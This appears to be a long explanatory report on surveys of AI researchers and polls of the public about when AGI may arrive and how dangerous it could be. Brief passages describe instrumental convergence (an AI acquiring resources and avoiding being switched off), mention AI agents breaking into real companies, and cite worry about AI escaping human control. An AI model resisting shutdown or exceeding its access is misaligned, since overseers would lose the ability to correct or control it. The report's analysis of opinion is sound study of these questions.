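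Neither people nor AI foresaw the Riemann proof. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them had not updated their answers recently. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

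### Who changed their minds

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd, who has written about AGI for years, included his own forecasts. When he wrote in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, critics accused him of believing company hype. On rereading the article, he decided that his numbers for the end of 2026 had been too low.

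His comparison counts against the argument from failed forecasts. Experts in the 1950s and 1960s overestimated how fast AI would progress, but experts in 2025 underestimated it, so a reader who automatically discounted their predictions would have been even further off. However, the comparison covers only progress in AI's abilities, not how fast businesses change.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November some experts were saying superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could start a runaway loop. Aaronson has become much less willing to rule things out. At a dinner the night before the Riemann announcement, someone asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

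Marcus and Narayanan have changed their views less. Marcus accepts the theorems but still denies that they bring AGI closer in any obvious way. Narayanan had already separated AI's abilities from its economic effects, so he can concede much about AI's mathematical ability without giving up his main position.

Some people may now be overreacting. P versus NP is the most famous open problem in computer science. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on one prediction market raised the chance that somebody would resolve it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, thought 5% had been too low but the jump was too large.

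## What surveys of AI researchers show, 2016 to 2026

Todd's comparison drew partly on forecasts by AI experts, and both sides of the dispute about AGI cite such experts. Several groups have surveyed researchers since 2016, so readers can check whether many of them doubt that AGI is near. The results bear mostly on the capability argument, partly on the control argument, and less on diffusion, because most of the questions were about what machines will be able to do, not when businesses will use them.

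### Etzioni's poll of 2016

Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers with long and distinguished records, to find out what they thought of Nick Bostrom's warnings. He wrote to 193 fellows, and 80 (41%) answered. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it.

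Of the 80, none chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the headline of his article, experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and was terrified of it would have chosen "more than 25 years". Only the 25% who chose "never" had ruled it out. The poll is good evidence that senior researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon. But superintelligence is more advanced than AGI, so some of them may have expected AGI much earlier.

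### Every task or every occupation

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals and offered each participant $50.

AI Impacts asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is achieved when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

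| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations in the last column should therefore never be later than the date for tasks beside it, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Respondents may picture something small, such as folding laundry, when they read "task", and a whole job, such as surgeon or head teacher, when they read "occupation". Because of this gap, people can cite the same survey to show that researchers expect AGI within a working lifetime, by quoting 2047, or that they don't, by quoting 2116.

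The form of the question also affected the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. Answers to the second form tended to imply later dates, so AI Impacts combined the results from both forms.

AI Impacts also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the dates are not those of a typical respondent. If three people give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, the average is 50%, although one person thinks it very likely and another very unlikely. In the combined forecast from the 2023 survey, the chance of this happening by 2027 was 10%. So these researchers thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon, but they did not dismiss the possibility.

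AI Impacts kept the wording of its survey questions nearly the same, so changes between surveys are more informative than any single date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Six years of steady progress in AI had hardly affected the forecast, which suggests that researchers had either expected that progress or not thought very hard about the date before ChatGPT.

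The result also depends on where respondents live. In 2016, researchers from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. No one has explained the difference convincingly. A survey that reached more Asian researchers would have produced an earlier date even if nobody's views had changed.

### What the 76% doubted

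People who doubt AGI now cite a later survey more often. It comes from a report on the future of AI research that AAAI (2025) published in March of that year, written by a panel of 24 researchers led by Francesca Rossi of IBM. The panel, which included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks as well as Russell, also surveyed the wider AAAI community, and 475 people responded. Two-thirds were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The report's introduction doesn't give a response rate.

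On one question, 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered every current approach.

Respondents were not asked when AGI would arrive or whether methods other than scaling would succeed. The 76% who doubted scaling could therefore include both researchers who expected someone to find a better method by 2030 and researchers who expected AGI in 2300. In the same survey, 62% of those who answered a question about reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system that reasoned as well as a person. These people had a different design in mind, so their doubts about scaling are not doubts about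 AGI in general. Rossi similarly believes, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*, that if anyone ever achieves AGI, it will be by combining neural networks with structured reasoning.

"Unlikely" is also a vague word. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that scaling will produce AGI by 2040 and a separate 30% chance that some new method will. This person would probably call the first "unlikely", but if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

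1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%

Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question behind the 76%, because respondents could choose their topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are consistent with about 160 respondents. If only 160 people answered the question on scaling, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, which would still leave a clear majority doubtful. A bigger problem than chance is that respondents chose both whether to take the survey and which topics to answer.

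Events since then have not settled whether the majority was right, partly because nobody knows exactly what counted as a current approach. AAAI had collected the answers by early 2025, when reasoning models were new. The agents of late 2026 are still built on language models, but they also depend on reinforcement learning and tools such as Lean. Researchers could disagree about whether that is scaling or the combination that Rossi recommended.

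### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the ForecastBench contest, set up a panel in 2025 that began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. The institute asks the same people new questions every few weeks or months, so changes in the results are less likely to come from a change in who answered. Most of the questions are about outcomes that can be checked on a set date.

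The first results appeared in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), where the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, about four times the share in 2025. This is one of the few expert forecasts that bear on the diffusion argument. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, the figure implied by Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the extra use would add 3 to 4% to output in about five years. That growth would be slower than AI companies predict, but several times faster than Acemoglu estimates.

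On capability, the same experts were too cautious in at least one case. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof ten months later. This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but the experts clearly expected it to take much longer.

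*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also reports that the uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts was about as large as the disagreement between experts. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies were predicting.

The panel's most quoted result has a problem with its wording. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave 28% to "slow" progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but transforms nothing. A reader objected that this summary misreported the answers, because the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each was. Someone 90% sure of moderate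 progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Even the slow scenario includes a fair amount of progress, so an expert who expected almost none had no suitable option.

The eighth round of questions, in June 2026, reportedly gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. That is three years later than the 2047 in AI Impacts' survey, but it does not mean that researchers have become more doubtful since 2023. The two surveys asked different people, and dates for AGI vary with the definition, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 shows. The June forecasts also came before that autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. A later round with the same wording would be a much better test of whether those events changed people's forecasts.

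The wording of some survey questions sets a higher bar for AGI than it seems to. For *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 231 experts and analysts in autumn 2023 whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of these, 49% called it unlikely and 45% likely. But a consensus could come years after AGI itself. Researchers already disagree about whether AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis would count as AGI, and some would probably keep disagreeing about any system.

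### Academics, company researchers and people who like surveys

Opinion inside AI companies seems to differ from that in universities, although the evidence from companies is a signed statement rather than a survey. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of that work.

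Because this was a petition, nobody knows how many employees read it and declined to sign. The signers asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause. Still, more than a thousand people with a financial interest in fast progress signed a warning about it.

Researchers at AI companies see unreleased models months before anyone else, which is a good reason to take their expectations seriously. But a person who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to join a company whose stated aim is to build it, so these companies' employees would expect AGI sooner than professors do even if they had no private information. Academics have interests too. Someone who has spent twenty years on symbolic reasoning knows a lot about what neural networks lack, but also has a reason to hope that they will not be enough for AGI.

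A survey by University College London (UCL) gives a more direct comparison, though on a narrower subject. Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing that survey, reports that 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

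The biggest differences come from who decides to take part, though a headline could fairly call all the participants "AI experts". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes volunteer forecasters, nearly three-quarters of whom said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of theforecasters expected high-level machine intelligence, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, which is 17 years before the date from AI Impacts' much larger group. Leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, answered similar questions before a meeting in 2026. The median among 59 of them was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

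Even the large surveys leave a lot of room for this effect. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 38% of those respondents are worried about extinction. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others are worried, to 91%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts' payment of $50 probably attracted some people with no strong opinion about the future. But if the people who ignore such emails think differently from those who answer, inviting ten times as many researchers will not correct the error.

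Survey organisers also tend to get results that match their own views. Etzioni, who doubted Bostrom's warnings, found that the experts shared his doubts. AI Impacts, which takes existential risk seriously, found that many researchers do too. The UCL team, which considers that risk overemphasised, found that few researchers bring it up. Each asked the question they thought mattered, which can explain the pattern without any cheating.

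### Doubt about dates and doubt about danger

AI Impacts' surveys suggest that researchers who think AGI is far off do not necessarily think it is safe. In 2023 the group asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. The same respondents' combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2047.

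About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the danger stayed at 5%. This may mean that distance was not the main reason they were calm about AGI. But the question set no deadline, so anyone who thought AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived had no reason to change their answer.

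Estimates of the danger are as sensitive to wording as the estimated dates. When AI Impacts asked instead about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, because a disaster from this one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause involving AI. Naming a specific cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. Neither number is a measurement of the risk, but both are evidence that many researchers do not think the risk is zero.

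The UCL team instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* gives the finding in its title. AAAI's respondents had similar priorities. Three-quarters of those who answered its questions on ethics named misinformation as one of the most pressing challenges, and 59% named privacy.

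These results conflict less with AI Impacts' than they seem to. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening. Similarly, most people would say they worry more about money than about a house fire, but they buy fire insurance. The open-ended question is better for learning what researchers think about day to day, but their probability estimates are a better guide to whether they would support precautions against a disaster.

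Among the people in Tech Brew's account, those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to think that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The volunteers in Epoch AI's article expected AGI early but were very worried about it, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. People who expect AGI soon therefore include both AI's strongest enthusiasts and its most frightened critics, so the date a researcher gives for AGI is a poor guide to how they view its risks.

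A smaller survey went to 1,090 AI professionals, and about 110 responded. They fell roughly into two groups: those who saw AI as a tool people can control, and those who saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. This split resembles the dispute over the normal technology view. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who find the subject unconvincing do not read about it.

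Researchers are also divided on what to do. According to The Decoder, 70% of respondents to AAAI's survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, although 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. Some opponents of a pause thought nobody could enforce one, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% also prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Most of the people who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI therefore cared how companies pursue it.

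*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, the work on the most advanced models. Less than two years earlier, 70% of respondents to AAAI's survey had opposed a pause. Opinion may have changed dramatically, since in the meantime AI agents had broken into real companies and more than a thousand industry employees had called for ways to slow down. But "slowing or stopping" is a much broader option than a pause, and a researcher who wanted slightly longer tests before each release could choose it. The result's meaning also depends on whether the respondents were a random sample of conference authors or volunteers like Epoch AI's.

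## What the public believes about AGI and its dangers

Polls show more public belief in AGI, and much more worry, than common descriptions of a doubtful public suggest. Many Americans expect AI to become more intelligent than people, and Americans as a group are more worried about AI than experts are. They are more doubtful that it will outdo professionals within ten years, and few rank it among the country's most urgent problems.

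Polls measure how many people agree with the capability or control argument, not whether either argument is correct. Pollsters rarely use the term AGI. They usually ask whether AI will become more intelligent than people, and leave respondents to decide what that means.

### Whether people expect AI to surpass them

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how likely it was that AI would "eventually become more intelligent than people". One in ten said AI already was, 44% said it was very or somewhat likely to happen, 27% said it was unlikely, and 19% were not sure.

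Five months earlier, the same company had apparently found the opposite. In a poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central (2025). In both polls, most people agreed with whichever outcome the question described, so many of them probably had no firm opinion. The Yahoo statement also combines two claims, and someone who was sure of the first may have accepted the second without much thought.

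In 2026 YouGov asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, a question that favours neither answer. Among respondents, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. So 58% thought AI could already think at least as well as the average person.

People are much more doubtful about particular jobs. In its spring survey, YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks, and how it will compare in a decade. The table gives the share who said AI was, or would be, better.

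| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

No majority expected AI to beat professionals within ten years at any of the 22 tasks on the full list. The two columns are also surprisingly close, as if most people expected AI to be only slightly better in 2036 than in 2026. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen tasks, so about 750 people rated each task. The small fall for translation could easily be chance.

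These answers are the best evidence that the public accepts something like the capability argument. But between 13 and 25% of people were unsure about each task, and asking about professionals sets a higher standard than asking about the average person. In an earlier YouGov survey of 30 tasks, 55% expected AI to translate better than professionals within a decade. The spring figure was ten points lower, although AI translation had not become worse in the meantime.

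### When they expect it

Few pollsters have asked the public when AGI will arrive. The best-known attempt is GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report on American opinion. Americans' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2026. The experts whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance by 2061.

The two surveys defined AGI differently. GovAI asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, which is an easier standard to meet than AI Impacts' standard of every task. GovAI also asked people how likely this was by certain years. Someone with no idea may answer "50%" for any year, and enough such answers will produce an early date. The result is therefore weak evidence that Americans in 2018 expected AGI within eight years, but it does not support the idea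 that the public was more sceptical than the experts.

Pollsters have recently asked how fast AI is developing instead of when AGI will arrive. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans said in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. The spring table suggests that they did not conclude that AI would soon overtake most professionals.

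### How many people fear it

Since 2023 YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines results from several of these surveys, including the first, the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, and YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
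|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have a margin of error of about four points. To compare two of them, the margins combine as

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The nine-point rise between late 2024 and spring 2026 is therefore probably real. But it only brought concern back to its level three years earlier, before reasoning models, coding agents and most of the other advances that have changed experts' minds.

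The total also hides a political split. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had seen the same advances, so the advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried.

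The question's wording is ambiguous, as one participant points out in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of two people who put the chance of extinction at one in a million, one might answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, and the other "not concerned" because the chance is so small.

Other wordings give very different totals, depending on whether the poll asks if extinction is possible, if it is likely, or how much it concerns people. In September, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity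 and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In YouGov's spring survey, 18% were very concerned about extinction from AI.

Some people fear AI while doubting that it will surpass humans. The headline from the Yahoo poll was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents thought it would never surpass human intelligence. If more than 50% gave the first answer, at least 11% must have given both (50 + 61 − 100). The two answers do not necessarily contradict each other, because a badly designed system in charge of weapons could do enormous damage without being exceptionally intelligent. Gary Marcus likewise considers agents dangerous partly because they are not very smart.

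Worry about AI in general is more common than worry about extinction. Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was again 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey covered 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

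For its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew asked 1,013 American experts the same question. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public in 2024. Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Neither question mentions AGI, and the experts work on AI, so they had already decided that it was worth building. Still, the public was more worried than the experts about AI in general, contrary to the usual picture of frightened experts and a relaxed public.

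### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In a May poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said too fast and 2% too slowly. NORC selects households at random, while YouGov surveys people from its volunteer panel and adjusts the results to match the population. Because the two polls reached similar results with different methods, it is less likely that either method alone produced the finding.

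CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances.

About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would probably call human control unimportant, so this figure is weak evidence of how likely they think AI is to escape it. The demand for rules is clearer, with 75% of people in YouGov's spring survey wanting more regulation of AI and 4% wanting less.

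These opinions fit only part of the normal technology view. Most people want to manage AI by law, as that view's supporters recommend, but they do not share the supporters' confidence that this will be fairly easy. They are also willing to slow the technology, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at coping with it.

### How AI ranks among other worries

Few people treat the danger as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not list it, while about 2% thought so and did. Roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction therefore listed AI, which made them hardly more likely to do so than other voters.

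Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI itself. In the spring, YouGov found that 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 57% about declining human oversight of decisions, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs, compared with the 18% for extinction. When YouGov first asked about extinction in 2023, at least four other possible causes of it concerned more people than AI did.

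This low ranking does not show that the public doubts AI is dangerous, though people who see AI as an ordinary technology could take it as support, since the public's priorities resemble their own. Voters choose their main issues partly by what affects them now and what a politician could do about it. Someone struggling to pay the rent may expect a catastrophe in 2050 and still vote on prices.

### Other countries

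American polls are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. In *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. South Koreans use advanced technology as much as almost anyone, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the gap.

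Britons, like Americans, have been growing more worried about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the technology. Because the rise was measured so soon after those warnings, it may fade when they are no longer in the news, as it did in the United States between 2023 and 2024.

### Why some people doubt it

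One common explanation for public doubt is that most people know AI only from ordinary chatbots. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but far fewer have watched an agent work for hours on a difficult program. Even ChatGPT users rarely chose its "thinking" models in the first year those models were available. The task ratings fit this explanation. People rated AI highest at translation, which anyone can try on a phone, and much lower at driving, which most Americans have never seen it do.

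If people dismissed AI because they lacked experience with it, those who know it best should be the most alarmed, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults that summer and found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, however, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. People more familiar with AI thus seem more hopeful about its everyday effects but more afraid of a disaster. Neither survey can show whether familiarity shaped these views or the reverse, since people who dislike AI are less likely to use it. Researchers could learn more by showing a random half of a sample what the latest agents can do and then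 asking everyone about AGI.

Years of exaggerated promises may also have made people doubtful. YouGov (2026) found in February that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, but people could say this because they expect a crash, dislike data centres or think AI is dangerous. Quinnipiac's result counts against this explanation, since people disappointed by hype would say that AI was developing more slowly than they had expected.

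Distrust of AI companies is widespread. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. In another Pew survey, described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it.

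For most people, distrust of AI companies seems to be a reason to worry about what they are building, rather than to dismiss their warnings about superintelligence as advertising. If distrust usually led to dismissal, the least trusting groups should also be the calmest. Young adults are among the least trusting, but according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), people under 30 are more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60.

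The best-supported explanation is that people have nearer worries, though this explains why AGI ranks low among their concerns better than it explains why they doubt it will come. People can easily believe in a danger and still ignore it when they expect it to affect others at some unknown date. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. 64% thought it would reduce the number of American jobs, while 36% of workers were concerned about their own job, hours or pay.

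Public opinion has shifted faster on local data centres than on AI's effect on the country. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people in early spring and again in summer. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at about 40%.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, has both kinds of worry. His main concern is losing his job, and he can picture self-driving trucks running day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, but said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A pollster who asked only for his biggest worry would record only his concern about jobs.

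### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics of AGI fears, including Milton Mueller, say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then measured participants' concern about each type of risk.

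Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Every group worried much more about the present harms. Repeated polls by YouGov (2025) fit this result. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37 to 43%, and the share very concerned about fake video and audio rose from 58 to 63%. If one worry had replaced the other, the two figures should have moved in opposite directions.

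The experiments showed people a few headlines, which is far less exposure than years of news coverage, so they cannot rule out a slow effect. They also measured what individuals felt, not what institutions did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so discussing superintelligence leaves less of it for deepfakes.

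Some critics argue that talk of extinction pushes present harms aside indirectly, by making AI sound powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk brought in money, critics would still have to show that the money reduced efforts to address present harms. Counting the hearings, research grants and enforcement staff that governments devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023 would test this better than another opinion poll.
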